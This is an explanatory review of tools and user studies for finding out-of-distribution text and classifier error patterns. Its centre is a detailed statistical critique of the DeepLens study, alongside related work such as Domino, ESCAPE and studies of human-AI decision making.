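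The system tests its current questions on each new text before using that text to revise them, so every test uses fresh data. It keeps a running total of the evidence for a change. In a simplified version with one question, the total M changes with each text like this:

new M = (1 + old M) × (1 + 0.5 × (a − ā))

Here a is 1 for a yes answer and 0 for a no, and ā is the average of a over 30 older texts. If 15 of them got a yes, ā is 0.5, so a yes multiplies M + 1 by 1.25 and a no multiplies it by 0.75. If M starts at 0, three yeses in a row raise it to 1.25, then 2.81, then 4.77, and a no after that lowers it to 4.32.

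If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1 and M grows by only about 1 per text. If 90% of new texts get a yes, the average multiplier is 1.2 and M grows much faster. A developer who sets the alarm at 300 will wait, on average, about 300 texts or more for a false alarm. This guarantee becomes exact only as the number of older texts grows, but in simulations 30 older texts were usually enough.

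Zhou and colleagues tested the system on restaurant reviews in which the share mentioning ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The language model, GPT-4.1-mini, quickly generated the right question. The system detected the change sooner than embedding-based detectors did, and almost as soon as a detector that was given the direction of the shift in advance. A stream of up to 350 reviews typically cost $2.26.

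They also applied it to clinical notes at the University of California, San Francisco, where software drafts notes and doctors correct them. The vendor updated the software in February 2026. In one stream, the share of notes from which doctors removed unnecessary or irrelevant content fell from 91% to 68%, and doctors also reported this improvement. A detector based on embeddings detected the change sooner because the whole structure of the drafts had changed, but the hospital's AI team found the descriptions more useful for deciding what to do.

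Some descriptions seemed to conflict. In one stream, the share of drafts with missing or incorrect details about medication, treatment or procedures fell from 59% to 43%. In another, the share of notes in which doctors corrected inaccuracies, such as medication orders, rose from 54% to 74%. The streams were different samples of the same notes, and the questions were worded differently. A developer who saw only one result could draw the wrong conclusion, so the analysis is worth repeating on several samples.

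### Describing errors

A developer may care more about which texts the classifier gets wrong than about how the new texts differ. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) tested whether automatic methods could describe known error patterns. The errors were language models' wrong answers to mathematics and health questions, so the results apply to text classifiers only indirectly.

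The known patterns were topics with at least one wrong answer for every two correct ones. Another language model rated how well the generated descriptions matched them, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). When GPT-4o was shown all the wrong answers and asked what they had in common, its descriptions scored 2.9 to 4.5, depending on the dataset and the model that made the errors. Descriptions from a version of D5 scored 2.4 to 3.4, and those from a method that clustered the questions before describing them scored 2.4 to 3.1.

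Descriptions that scored 3 often left out something important. When the methods also received the models' reasoning, some descriptions became vaguer and mentioned only a problem's complexity or number of steps. Such descriptions may fit many correct answers as well as many errors, so they give little guidance.

### Rare types

Rare types of text are easy to miss. If parking notices make up 1% of the new texts, a random sample of five has only about a 5% chance of including one. Even if the sample includes a notice and the language model describes it correctly, the description scores at most 0.01, so it ranks below a description that fits 30% of new texts and 25% of old ones, which scores 0.05. An SAE is run on every text, but Jiang and colleagues ignore features whose frequency differs by less than three percentage points between old and new texts, so their toolkit would miss the notices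 too.

Running an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector first would help. Suppose 100 of 10,000 new texts are parking notices, and a detector flags 400 texts, including 80 of the notices. The notices now make up 20% of the texts to be described, so a correct description could score up to 0.2. Describing one cluster at a time could raise the score further.

### True but irrelevant descriptions

A description such as "mentions food" can be accurate without revealing a problem, because the classifier may label restaurant reviews correctly. If the developer has labels for some of the new texts, comparing misclassified texts with correctly classified ones is more informative. Stringham and colleagues suggest two measures for judging an error pattern:

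- coverage = errors that fit the description / all errors
- error ratio = errors that fit the description / correct answers that fit it

Suppose a classifier makes 40 errors, and a description fits 10 of them along with 20 correctly labeled texts. Its coverage is 25% and its error ratio is 0.5. A description with high coverage but a low error ratio is probably too broad.

An experiment can also show whether a described feature affects the classifier. In 2022, Zhong and colleagues' automatic method described the spam in a collection of text messages as having more hyperlinks. They then took ten of their own research messages that contained links and gave them to a classifier trained on this collection. It labeled all ten as spam, but none after they removed the links. This is stronger evidence than the description alone, which shows only a correlation.

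### What still needs a person

A person still has to choose the goal, decide whether a difference matters and check that a description means what it seems to mean. People can also help group errors. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to choose which of a toxicity classifier's errors an annotator should check for a shared pattern. On several groups of errors, the method achieved competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available labels for group membership.

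Even a good description can mislead people who apply it too widely. Stringham and colleagues taught 20 people descriptions of a language model's strengths and weaknesses, then asked them when they would use the model. Eighteen became better at predicting its failures. But on questions about machine learning, accuracy fell from 50% to 8%, apparently because people applied descriptions that didn't clearly fit.

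None of these papers compares automatic descriptions with an interactive tool such as DeepLens on the same task. In the closest comparison, a small test from 2022, one of the researchers read 20 texts from each of ten clusters of Wikipedia sentences and described what each cluster's texts had in common. Human judges then compared sentences from inside and outside each cluster. The researcher's descriptions averaged a pairwise score of 0.77, and the system's averaged 0.80. The researcher had picked the best of the system's five descriptions for each cluster, so the 0.80 reflects human judgment too. The researcher also worked without the word clouds, filters and highlights that DeepLens provides.

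## What the DeepLens user study found

Song and colleagues tested whether people find more with clusters, word clouds and highlights than with a plain list of flagged texts. Their 24 participants looked for types of out-of-distribution (OOD) text once with DeepLens and once with a reduced version of it.

### Two tools with the same detector

The reduced version, called the baseline, had no Cluster View and no Highlighting View. It kept the threshold slider, the charts of OOD scores and the two lists of flagged and accepted texts, which people could sort, filter and search. The paper's abstract understates the baseline by saying it had "no interaction or visualization support".

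For each task, both tools used the same classifier, detector and preset threshold, so any difference between them should come from the clusters, word clouds and highlights, not from better detection.

Song and colleagues recruited participants through mailing lists at the University of Alberta. Ten were master's students, ten were doctoral students, three were professional developers and one was a data scientist. Nineteen had only a year of experience with language processing, and four had never heard of OOD data. They roughly matched DeepLens's intended users, although most were students rather than developers responsible for a deployed classifier.

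Each person did two different tasks in a video session of about an hour, one with each tool. Before each task, they watched a five-minute tutorial and practised for five minutes. They then had 20 minutes to answer three questions:

- Is this a background shift or a semantic shift?
- How many OOD types did you find?
- Why is each type OOD, and which texts belong to it?

Song and colleagues varied the order of the tools and the tasks, a method called counterbalancing, because practice may help people do better on their second task. The 24 participants completed 48 sessions, six for each combination of task and tool.

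### The four tasks

Song and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT classifier for each task, then mixed new in-distribution (ID) texts with OOD texts. The last two columns show the classifier's accuracy in percent on ID texts held out of training and on the mixture.

| Task | ID texts | OOD texts | Shift | ID accuracy | Accuracy on mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Topic | 300 Wikipedia texts in four DBPedia classes, such as companies and athletes | 700 in ten other classes, such as animals and films | Semantic | 98.5 | 28 |
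| 2. Sentiment | 495 IMDB film reviews | 505 Yelp business reviews | Background | 93.5 | 89 |
| 3. Emotion | 644 tweets expressing sadness or fear | 356 expressing joy, anger, surprise or love | Semantic | 99.2 | 31 |
| 4. Fake news | 2,000 items on US politics | 2,500 items on COVID-19 or celebrity gossip | Background | 89.5 | 67 |

Accuracy in Task 1 was bound to be low, because 700 of the 1,000 texts belonged to none of the classifier's categories. The figures for Task 3 are inconsistent. A classifier that is right on 99.2% of ID texts should label about 64% of that mixture correctly, but the reported accuracy is 31%. The paper may have swapped the numbers of ID and OOD texts.

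The two background shifts differed greatly in how much they hurt the classifier. If each classifier did as well on the ID part of the mixture as on the held-out ID texts, the table implies an accuracy of about 85% on the Yelp reviews in Task 2, but only about 49% on the gossip and COVID-19 news in Task 4. With two labels, 49% is about what guessing would achieve. The study counted finding a kind of Yelp review and finding the COVID-19 items as one correct type each, although the COVID-19 items revealed a much more serious problem.

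### Correct types found

People found more correct types with DeepLens in all four tasks. The table gives the mean number per person, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Task | Types to find | Baseline | DeepLens | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Topic | 10 | 2.3 (1–4) | 7.0 (4–8) | < 0.001 |
| 2. Sentiment | 2 | 1.0 (1–1) | 1.7 (1–2) | 0.010 |
| 3. Emotion | 4 | 1.2 (0–2) | 3.5 (3–4) | < 0.001 |
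| 4. Fake news | 2 | 0.5 (0–1) | 2.0 (2–2) | 0.001 |

Over all tasks, people found an average of 3.54 correct types with DeepLens and 1.25 with the baseline. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the tools were equally good.

The abstract's phrase for this is "nearly twice more types", which a reader could easily take to mean nearly twice as many. People found 1.25 types with the baseline and 2.29 more than that with DeepLens, which is a 183% increase, or 2.8 times as many.

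Task 1 contributes about half of the overall gain because it had ten types to find. The differences in means for the four tasks are 4.7, 0.7, 2.3 and 1.5, which add up to 9.2. Without Task 1, people still found 2.7 times as many types with DeepLens (means of about 2.4 and 0.9).

The other tasks may have been too easy to show the full benefit of DeepLens. In 13 of the 18 DeepLens sessions for Tasks 2, 3 and 4, participants found every type and so could not have scored higher.

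People identified the kind of shift about equally well with both tools. All 24 participants answered correctly with DeepLens, and 22 did with the baseline. If the tool had no effect, both wrong answers would still come from the same tool about half the time. The lists of texts alone seem to have been enough for people to recognize, for example, that the reviews had changed from films to businesses.

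### Wrong types

People also reported fewer wrong types with DeepLens, an average of 0.52 compared with 1.64 for the baseline (p = 0.009), with medians of 0 and 1. This is evidence against the possibility that people reported more correct types simply because they guessed more freely when they saw clusters.

Song and colleagues don't report what share of the answers was correct, but the means allow a rough calculation:

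- DeepLens: 3.54 / (3.54 + 0.52) = 87%
- Baseline: 1.25 / (1.25 + 1.64) = 43%

A developer working from the baseline's answers would therefore have spent more than half the time on types that weren't there, whereas only about one in eight of the types investigated using DeepLens would have been absent.

These percentages are approximate because 0.52 and 1.64 can't be averages of 24 whole numbers. They would fit 12 wrong types from 23 people and 36 from 22, so Song and colleagues may have left out a few sessions when they counted wrong answers. The gap between 87% and 43% is too wide for any omitted sessions to matter much.

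The paper credits the drop in wrong types mainly to the Highlighting View, and partly to being able to compare OOD texts with ID texts. In the survey, 17 of the 24 participants called this comparison helpful. But people using the baseline could also open both lists and compare texts, though without highlights, so the comparison alone can't explain why they made more mistakes.

### User confidence

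After each task, participants rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were about the OOD issues they had found. The mean rating was 6.17 with DeepLens and 5.04 with the baseline (p = 0.002), and the medians were 6 and 5. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in means, estimated from the p-value, is roughly 0.4 to 1.8 points.

The abstract reports this as "22% more confidence", which comes from dividing 6.17 by 5.04. A percentage isn't very meaningful here because the scale has no natural zero. If the same seven answers were numbered from 0 to 6, the means would be 5.17 and 4.04, and the gain would be 28%. Ortloff, Martius and colleagues (2025) warn in *Small, Medium, Large?* that relative units such as percentages can confuse readers. It is clearer to say that user confidence rose by 1.1 points on a 7-point scale.

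The baseline ratings are more worrying than the difference, because people rated their confidence at about 5 out of 7 even though fewer than half of the types they reported were correct. They received no feedback during the task, and a wrong type can look convincing to someone who has read only a few of the texts. A developer therefore shouldn't treat a colleague's moderate confidence as evidence that a reported type is real.

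However, a rating of 5 doesn't correspond to a particular probability of being right, and people gave only one rating for the whole task. The averages also don't show whether the people who made the most mistakes were less confident than the others. To answer that, a later study would need to collect a separate rating for each type and compare it with whether that type was correct.

### Workload and comments

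Because extra views could make a tool more tiring to use, participants also answered five questions from the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. Song and colleagues found no significant difference in mental demand (p = 0.22), hurry (0.24), effort (0.26) or frustration (0.75).

DeepLens's workload could still be somewhat higher or lower than the other tool's without the study detecting it. With 24 ratings per tool, the test used has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.8 standard deviations or larger, which is already a large effect by the usual guidelines that Ortloff and colleagues describe.

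On the fifth question, people rated their own performance 0.88 points higher with DeepLens (p = 0.049). This is weak evidence on its own because five independent tests have about a 23% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 when there are no real differences. But it is consistent with how many types people actually found.

The participants' comments help explain the results. With the baseline, people usually opened a text at random and worked through the list. One called it "tedious to go through all the data point one by one". With DeepLens, 19 of the 24 participants began with the keywords of a cluster. One person copied keywords from a word cloud into the filter to find more texts of the same type, which combined a new feature with one the baseline also had. Another used the clusters to find the COVID-19 and entertainment categories "super quick".

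Of the 24 participants, 23 found DeepLens more helpful than the baseline, and 23 said they would like to use it on their own models. These answers are weaker evidence than the scores, because participants could see which tool had more features and may have guessed which one the researchers had built. Four participants asked for better filters, such as the option to combine conditions, and one wanted a search that would also find words with similar meanings.

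### How far six people per group can be trusted

Each average score in the table of results comes from only six people per tool, so one unusually quick participant could noticeably change it. But in every task, the lowest score with DeepLens was at least as high as the highest score with the baseline.

In Tasks 3 and 4, all six people using DeepLens did better than all six using the baseline. There are 924 ways to divide 12 people into two groups of six, and only two put the six best scores in one group. If the tools were equally good, a result this clear would occur about 0.2% of the time in each task.

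The evidence from Task 2 is weaker. Four people found both types, and all four used DeepLens. If the tool had made no difference, all four would have been in the same group about 6% of the time.

Song and colleagues used Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two means by an estimate of how much that difference would vary by chance:

t = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s² is the variance of the scores in a group and n is the number of people. The paper gives t = 6.14 for both Task 1 and Task 3. The repeated value isn't a copying error, because both results can be calculated from the other published figures. In Task 1, scores of 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 8 with DeepLens and 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4 with the baseline match every number in the paper and give t = 4.67 / 0.76 = 6.14. In Task 3, the scores must have been 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4 with DeepLens and 0, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2 with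 the baseline, which give t = 2.33 / 0.38 = 6.14. The difference and its expected variation are both half as large as in Task 1, so the ratio is the same.

The p-value for Task 2 seems wrong. All six people using the baseline scored 1, so that group has no variance, and Welch's test gives a p-value of about 0.025. The published value of 0.010 matches the ordinary t-test, which assumes both groups have the same variance.

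### One person, two scores

Welch's test is meant for two groups of different people, so it is appropriate within a single task, where nobody used both tools. But Song and colleagues also used it for the overall comparisons of types found, wrong types, user confidence and workload, where every participant had a score for each tool. A paired test, which uses the difference between each person's two scores, would have suited these comparisons better.

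The choice of test matters because some people give higher ratings than others regardless of the tool. Suppose three people rate their effort at 2, 4 and 6 with one tool and at 3, 5 and 7 with the other. Each person's rating rose by one point, which a paired test would treat as a consistent change. Welch's test doesn't account for who gave which rating, so it produces a t of only 0.61, which is far from significant.

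If participants' ratings followed this pattern, a paired test would make the gain in user confidence look more certain. The workload findings are more open to doubt, because a paired test might have detected a difference that Welch's test missed. The paper doesn't explain why it uses Welch's test.

For the number of types, Welch's test could also err in the other direction and overstate the certainty. Participants who did Task 1 with DeepLens used the baseline on a task with far fewer types, so a high score with one tool may often have come with a low score with the other. The tests for the separate tasks avoid this problem, and they also favour DeepLens.

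### Unusually large effects

The differences are so large that some caution about their size is reasonable. Cohen's d expresses a difference between two means in standard deviations. For two groups of n people each, it can be calculated from t:

d = t × √(2/n)

With six people per group, this gives 3.5 for Tasks 1 and 3, 1.8 for Task 2 and 3.9 for Task 4. Ortloff and colleagues collected effect sizes from 599 papers at CHI, the human-computer interaction conference where DeepLens appeared, and suggest 1.09 as the benchmark for a large effect between separate groups. The effects in all four tasks exceed this benchmark, and three are more than three times as large.

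Ortloff and colleagues also found that papers with smaller samples tended to report larger effects, with a correlation of −0.29 for studies that compared separate groups. One likely reason is that a small study reaches statistical significance only when the measured effect is large, and significant results are easier to publish. The median sample for such comparisons was 50 people, while each DeepLens task had 12. A larger study would probably still find an advantage, but a smaller one.

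### Who decided what counted as a type

Song and colleagues judged the answers themselves. They counted an answer as correct only if it differed significantly from the ID data and contained words that represented a group of texts. They don't mention judges from outside the team, a check on whether two judges agreed, or any attempt to hide which tool a participant had used.

The first criterion may have favoured DeepLens because its users could copy representative words from the word clouds into their answers. Baseline users had to think of such words themselves, and may have recognized a group of texts without describing it well enough to get credit.

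Most answers probably left little room for bias, though. In Tasks 1, 3 and 4, the types seem to match known classes or sources, and anyone can check whether "animals" is one of the DBPedia classes. Participants also had to list texts for each type, so a judge could look at the examples. The paper doesn't report how many of these texts participants assigned to the right type.

It is less clear how specific an answer had to be. Three of the ten types in Task 1 were animals, plants and natural places. A participant who wrote "nature" might have seen examples of all three but received credit for one type or for none. Unlike the baseline, DeepLens suggested how finely to divide the texts by showing them in separate clusters.

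This could explain part of the large gap in Task 1. If the 700 OOD texts were spread evenly over the ten types, a random sample of 20 would include 8.8 types on average, because 10 × (1 − 0.9²⁰) = 8.8. People using the baseline had 20 minutes but named only 2.3 correct types. Some may have read very few texts, or mostly similar texts from the top of the list. Others may have seen more types than they named. Grouping texts at a useful level of detail is part of a developer's job, so help with it is a benefit. But the scores don't show how much of the gain came from finding texts and how much came from deciding where one type ended and the next began.

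Another problem with Task 2 is that Song and colleagues scored answers out of two types of OOD text without naming the types. All the OOD texts came from Yelp, which covers far more than two sorts of business, so readers can't tell what the six people using the baseline missed when each found only one type.

### Types that suit topic clusters

Many of the types of text in the study were easy to recognize from their words. Texts about villages share little vocabulary with texts about albums, and reports on COVID-19 share little with celebrity gossip. Clusters with word clouds are well suited to showing such differences.

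Results from *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* suggest that other collections would be harder. Arora and colleagues trained a word-counting model on both ID and OOD examples. It had an AUROC of 99.6% on the DBPedia split that Task 1 used, but only 72.0% on the HuffPost articles. These figures measure how well words separate known classes from unseen ones, not how well they separate the unseen classes from each other. Still, they suggest that the most frequent words would be less informative for HuffPost.

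Task 3 is a better test of DeepLens because people can express joy or anger about almost any topic. Participants still found 3.5 of the four emotions on average. Words such as "happy" and "angry" may have made some clusters easy to name, but the result suggests that DeepLens can help people find more than new topics.

The OOD types were also common. By the published counts, OOD texts made up 36% to 70% of each collection, and each type in Task 1 had about 70 texts if the texts were split evenly among types. No task tested whether people can find a rare type, which K-means may not put in its own cluster.

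Song and colleagues anticipated some of these concerns. They chose common language-processing tasks from earlier research and public benchmarks, and included two examples of each kind of shift. They acknowledge that the study can't confirm that DeepLens works for every task, and suggest trying it on question answering and natural language inference. In natural language inference, the important change may be in how two sentences are related, which a word cloud can't show.

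### Clusters or highlights

DeepLens had both extra views and the baseline had neither, so the scores can't show how much each view contributed. Song and colleagues say this and suggest comparing versions with one feature switched off. Two more groups would be enough for a first test, one with only the clusters added to the baseline and one with only the highlights.

The best evidence so far comes from the recordings and surveys, which suggest that the clusters helped most. Twenty-three of the 24 participants relied heavily on the Cluster View. Twenty-two agreed that the clusters were helpful, and 18 agreed that the highlighted words were. When participants explained in their own words why they preferred DeepLens, 17 mentioned the Cluster View and five mentioned the Highlighting View.

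Song and colleagues suggest that the clusters sped up the search for types and the highlights prevented mistakes. This is plausible, and one participant described using the highlighted words to check a guess about whether a text was OOD. But clusters may also prevent mistakes, since they show whether a suspected type includes 50 texts or just one. The highlights could have helped people understand what a text was about, but not why the detector flagged it.

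Both views were tested at least once before the main study. In the notes to their published code, Song and colleagues thank pilot study participants for helping them improve DeepLens. They don't describe a similar effort to improve the baseline, such as adding the better filters that participants asked for. The study therefore shows that DeepLens works better than its own lists without clusters and highlights, but a well-designed search tool might have narrowed the gap.

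### What the study leaves open about detectors

Every participant used a detector based on maximum softmax probability (MSP) in both sessions. The study didn't test a detector without a person to interpret its output, and it didn't vary the detector's quality. The results therefore measure what exploration adds to detection, but they can't show whether a developer with limited time should improve the detector or build better views.

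Only two participants tried changing the detector's threshold, and both returned to the preset value. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the preset was a good starting point. It may also mean that people with 20 minutes and no experience of OOD data saw no reason to question the preset. The study can't show what happens when the threshold is badly chosen.

The paper also doesn't report how well the detector separated ID from OOD texts. The nearest figure for Task 2 is the 67.1% AUROC that Arora and colleagues measured for MSP with RoBERTa on IMDB and Yelp. If the detector in Task 2 was similarly weak, its list of flagged texts would have included many ordinary film reviews. People using DeepLens still found 1.7 of the two types on average. Clusters may have helped them set the film reviews aside, but only a comparison with a better detector could show how much the false alarms hindered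 them.

A version with clusters and no detector would be just as informative. In Task 1, 70% of the texts were OOD, so someone could have clustered all 1,000 texts and recognized most of the new subjects without OOD scores. If only 1% had been OOD, the same person might have searched through dozens of ordinary clusters first. A detector should save the most work when OOD texts are that rare, but they weren't nearly that rare in any of the four tasks.

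## What other user studies show about accuracy and confidence

People who used DeepLens found more correct types of out-of-distribution (OOD) text and were more confident in their answers, but that study covered only one tool and 24 people. Researchers have also tested related tools, mostly with images. For each study, it matters whether anyone checked participants' findings on new data, whether confident participants were right, and whether the tool was compared with a fair alternative.

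### Testing descriptions on more photographs

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked 15 computer science students to work out where an image model fails. The model detects everyday objects in photographs, and an error is an object that was there but that the model missed. The objects in the study were airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli.

For each object, the researchers made 12 groups of photographs, four with each of three methods. Two of the methods, the algorithms Domino and PlaneSpot, search for error slices by clustering the photographs' embeddings while taking the model's errors into account. The third, a baseline, picked errors at random. Each student saw 12 of the 60 groups without knowing which method had produced them, and three students saw each group.

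Each group contained 20 photographs with the model's errors marked. For each group, the student wrote one description of where the model does badly, such as broccoli on pizza, then selected the photographs that fit it and rated how hard the group was to describe. This produced 180 descriptions.

Johnson and colleagues then tested the descriptions. They used CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text, to find candidate photographs, and selected up to 40 that really fit each description. They compared the model's accuracy on these with its accuracy on 100 typical photographs of the same object:

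gap = accuracy on typical photographs − accuracy on photographs that fit the description

A description counted as correct if the gap between the model's accuracy on typical photographs and its accuracy on photographs matching the description was more than 20 percentage points. For example, if the model finds skis in 70% of typical photographs of skis but only 45% of those taken at night, the gap is 25 points and "skis at night" counts as correct.

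For 136 of the 180 descriptions, they found at least 15 photographs that fit. The table gives the results. The number of descriptions tested for each method can be calculated from the published percentages and totals.

| Source of the group | Descriptions tested | Correct | Photographs that fit, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 51 | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 41 | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 44 | 73% | 12.9 |

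Only Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant. Even that evidence is weaker than 44 independent descriptions would provide, because the descriptions came from at most 20 clusters, and those of the same cluster will often be right or wrong together.

The untested descriptions (16 for Domino, 19 for PlaneSpot and 9 for random errors) could also change the comparison. If all of them were wrong, the percentages correct would be 53%, 33% and 30%, so Domino would still lead but PlaneSpot would barely beat random errors. Because these descriptions were left out, the study also shows little about rare kinds of photograph.

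The test photographs came from the same collection that the algorithms had searched, so some of the errors that gave a student an idea may also have helped to confirm it.

### Coherent clusters can be misleading

A cluster is coherent if most of its items fit one description. Earlier researchers often took coherence as a sign that an algorithm had found a real weakness. Johnson and colleagues found almost no connection between the two. For the Domino and PlaneSpot clusters, the number of photographs that fit a description correlated at 0.08 with the size of the gap and at 0.06 with whether the description was correct. Of the descriptions that fit at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% overall.

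The likely reason is that these algorithms look for groups with many errors. Suppose a model finds the skis in 70% of all photographs that contain them, and also in 70% of the 200 taken on chairlifts, so it misses them in 60 chairlift photographs. An algorithm could group 18 of those errors with two correct cases. A student would see 20 chairlift photographs with an accuracy of 10% and conclude that the model does worse on chairlifts. That description fits every photograph in the group, but the model is as accurate on chairlift photographs overall as it is on the rest.

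The three students who saw each cluster often described it differently. Their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the 40 clusters and all different for 30%. *HiBug2* (2025), which presents another tool for finding error slices, cites this study as evidence that such slices have no single correct definition. It also reports that fixing one slice improved accuracy on slices that overlapped it. A slightly wrong description may therefore still lead to a useful repair, but a developer who followed one like "chairlifts" would collect photographs that the model doesn't need.

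### Would the same happen with text?

DeepLens groups texts by their hidden features and has no labels for new texts, so it can't pick out errors as Domino does. But its Cluster View shows only flagged texts by default, which can create a similar problem. Suppose the training data include many horror film reviews, and the detector flags 40 of 1,000 new ones. Those 40 could form a cluster with "horror" and "scary" in its word cloud. A developer might conclude that horror is a new subject, although the detector accepted the other 960 reviews. Looking at the accepted texts in the same cluster would prevent this mistake.

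The finding applies more directly to InfEmbed, which uses true labels to group errors. One of its clusters contained business articles labeled as world news, seemingly because they mentioned countries. To test that explanation, a developer would need to measure the classifier's accuracy on other business articles that mention countries.

Such tests may be easier with text than with images. A developer can search for every review that contains "horror", and a language model can check descriptions that don't depend on one word. But reading 20 reviews takes much longer than looking at 20 photographs, so people may settle for an explanation based on a few keywords.

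There is little direct evidence either way. The toxicity experiments by Zhang and colleagues used text, but people had already defined the error groups, so the experiments don't show how often people describe an unknown group correctly.

### Comparing new images with training images

*Contrastive Identification of Covariate Shift in Image Data* (Olson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether clusters are the best starting point for finding a shift. Sixty participants looked at photographs of faces in which some features appeared only in the new images. These features were glasses, smiles and neckties in one task, and hats and facial hair in the other. Participants had 10 to 20 minutes per task and could report up to five differences.

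Each person did one task starting from single images and the other starting from clusters. Both versions showed training images on the left and new images on the right, with the most suspicious ones at the top. In the single-image version, people chose an image from a list ranked by OOD score and saw its nearest neighbours from both sets. In the cluster version, they chose one of the ten clusters with the highest average scores.

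The study also compared two ways of measuring which images are similar. Half the participants used features from a general image classifier. The other half used features from a network trained to estimate this ratio:

density ratio = how common such images are in the training data / how common they are in the new data

A low ratio suggests an OOD image. The network has to learn what has changed to estimate this ratio, so its features should bring out the differences people are looking for. Both groups of participants saw the same OOD scores, and only the choice of similar images differed. The table shows how many of the 15 people in each condition found each difference.

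| Start from | Features | Glasses | Smiles | Neckties | Hats | Facial hair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single image | General | 4 | 6 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Cluster | General | 4 | 7 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| Single image | Density ratio | 7 | 13 | 4 | 15 | 6 |
| Cluster | Density ratio | 11 | 7 | 1 | 15 | 2 |

Starting from single images with density-ratio features worked best overall. Starting from clusters worked better only for glasses, where one cluster contained the faces with sunglasses, but the difference was not statistically significant. Neckties and facial hair were hard to find from clusters, possibly because they were spread across several.

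People who started from clusters also reported more differences that didn't exist, about 1.5 per task compared with 1.0. In the task with glasses, smiles and neckties, single images raised precision by at least 0.37, as the paper says, but only with density-ratio features. With general features, precision rose by 0.07, from 0.35 to 0.42.

These results seem to conflict with the DeepLens study, in which the better tool included clusters. But the DeepLens baseline offered plain lists, while Olson and colleagues showed each image's neighbours from both the training data and the new data. A fairer conclusion is that people need to compare similar items, and clusters are one way to find them. DeepLens might improve if it showed the nearest training texts beside a flagged text.

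The choice of detector also mattered. In 80 trials with other face attributes, the density ratio detected shifted images with an AUROC of 80%, while a score based on a classifier's top probability, like the one in DeepLens, reached only 55%.

### Studies with a simpler tool or none

The choice of baseline can make a tool look better than it is. *ESCAPE* (2023) describes a tool for finding misleading associations in image classifiers, such as between grass and dogs. In its evaluation, 11 people used the full tool and 11 others used a table of predicted and true classes with a list of images. The researchers had planted five associations in the training data. The table below shows how many people found each one.

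| Association | ESCAPE | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Cages with cats | 8 | 2 |
| Grass with dogs | 7 | 1 |
| People with dogs | 6 | 4 |
| Red or pink objects with cats | 1 | 0 |
| Jeans or sky blue with dogs | 0 | 1 |

Participants found an average of 2.0 associations each with ESCAPE and 0.7 with the baseline. The gain is large for the associations with cages and grass, but the difference for the association with people could easily be due to chance. Hardly anyone found the two weakest associations with either tool. The researchers say they used a simple baseline because they couldn't run rival tools, so the study shows only that ESCAPE beats a basic display.

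*ESCAPE* includes a comparison with randomly chosen images, which the evaluation of OoDAnalyzer lacked. Using 200 images chosen to weaken the link between grass and dogs raised the classifier's accuracy from 91.8% to 93.2%. With 200 random images, accuracy was 91.5%. The gain therefore came from what people had found, not just from processing more images.

Chen and colleagues evaluated OoDAnalyzer by testing its detector and image layout and by running two case studies, one on animals and one on eye scans. They did not include a comparison group that used a simpler tool. The doctors who explored the eye scans had also helped set the tool's requirements, so they probably understood it better than a new user would.

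Case studies can still reveal real problems. *Zeno* (2023) presents a general tool for comparing a model's performance on different groups of data and follows four people who used it to examine real systems. One of them was auditing a breast cancer model with 80% accuracy and found that it did significantly worse on images of denser tissue, which earlier analysis with Python scripts had missed. But none of the four systems was a text classifier, and because the study had no comparison condition, it can't show whether another tool would have revealed the same problem.

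*iSEA* (2022) presents a tool for text. It looks for simple rules that describe errors, such as "the tweet contains this phrase", and shows how often each phrase occurred in the training data. In the paper's example, developers trained a sentiment classifier on tweets from 2013 to 2016 and tested it on tweets from 2017. Errors were common in tweets containing "kim jong un", a name absent from the training data.

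Three language-processing experts tried iSEA in 45-minute interviews. All three completed an error analysis, and two noticed possible mistakes in the dataset's labels. The experts spent most of their time reading the tweets. The interviews had no baseline and did not count correct findings, and the paper leaves a formal comparison with other tools to future work.

### Help with individual decisions

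*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) reports a much larger study, with 1,296 people for each of three tasks. Participants made predictions about individual cases, some of which differed from the model's training data, rather than looking for types of OOD data.

Two of the tasks used tables of facts about defendants from the ICPSR and COMPAS datasets. People predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial or commit another crime within two years. The OOD cases were defendants younger than those in the training data. The third task used text. People read a short biography and chose the subject's profession from five options, such as surgeon or teacher. Its OOD cases were biographies of fewer than 281 characters.

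Each person judged ten in-distribution (ID) and ten OOD cases. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the model alone and of people working without its help.

| Task | People, ID | Model, ID | People, OOD | Model, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | 60.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
| COMPAS | 60.0 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| Biographies | 63.5 | 84.1 | 68.4 | 76.6 |

The model's lead over people was smaller on OOD cases than on ID cases in every task, so people had a better chance of improving on its predictions. But people with the model's help never did significantly better than the model alone, and on biographies they did significantly worse, both ID and OOD.

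Some participants saw the model's prediction with the important words or facts highlighted. Others could also change the input and see how the prediction changed. In the biography task, they could delete words, change how many words were highlighted and look up each word's weight. Seeing the predictions and highlights made people more accurate on biographies than having no help, but the interactive features didn't raise accuracy further in any task or make people less likely to accept wrong predictions.

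Yet in both tasks about defendants, people were more likely to call the help useful when it was interactive. The biography task showed no significant difference. People can therefore prefer an interactive tool without making better decisions with it, which is another reason to give little weight to participants' preference for DeepLens.

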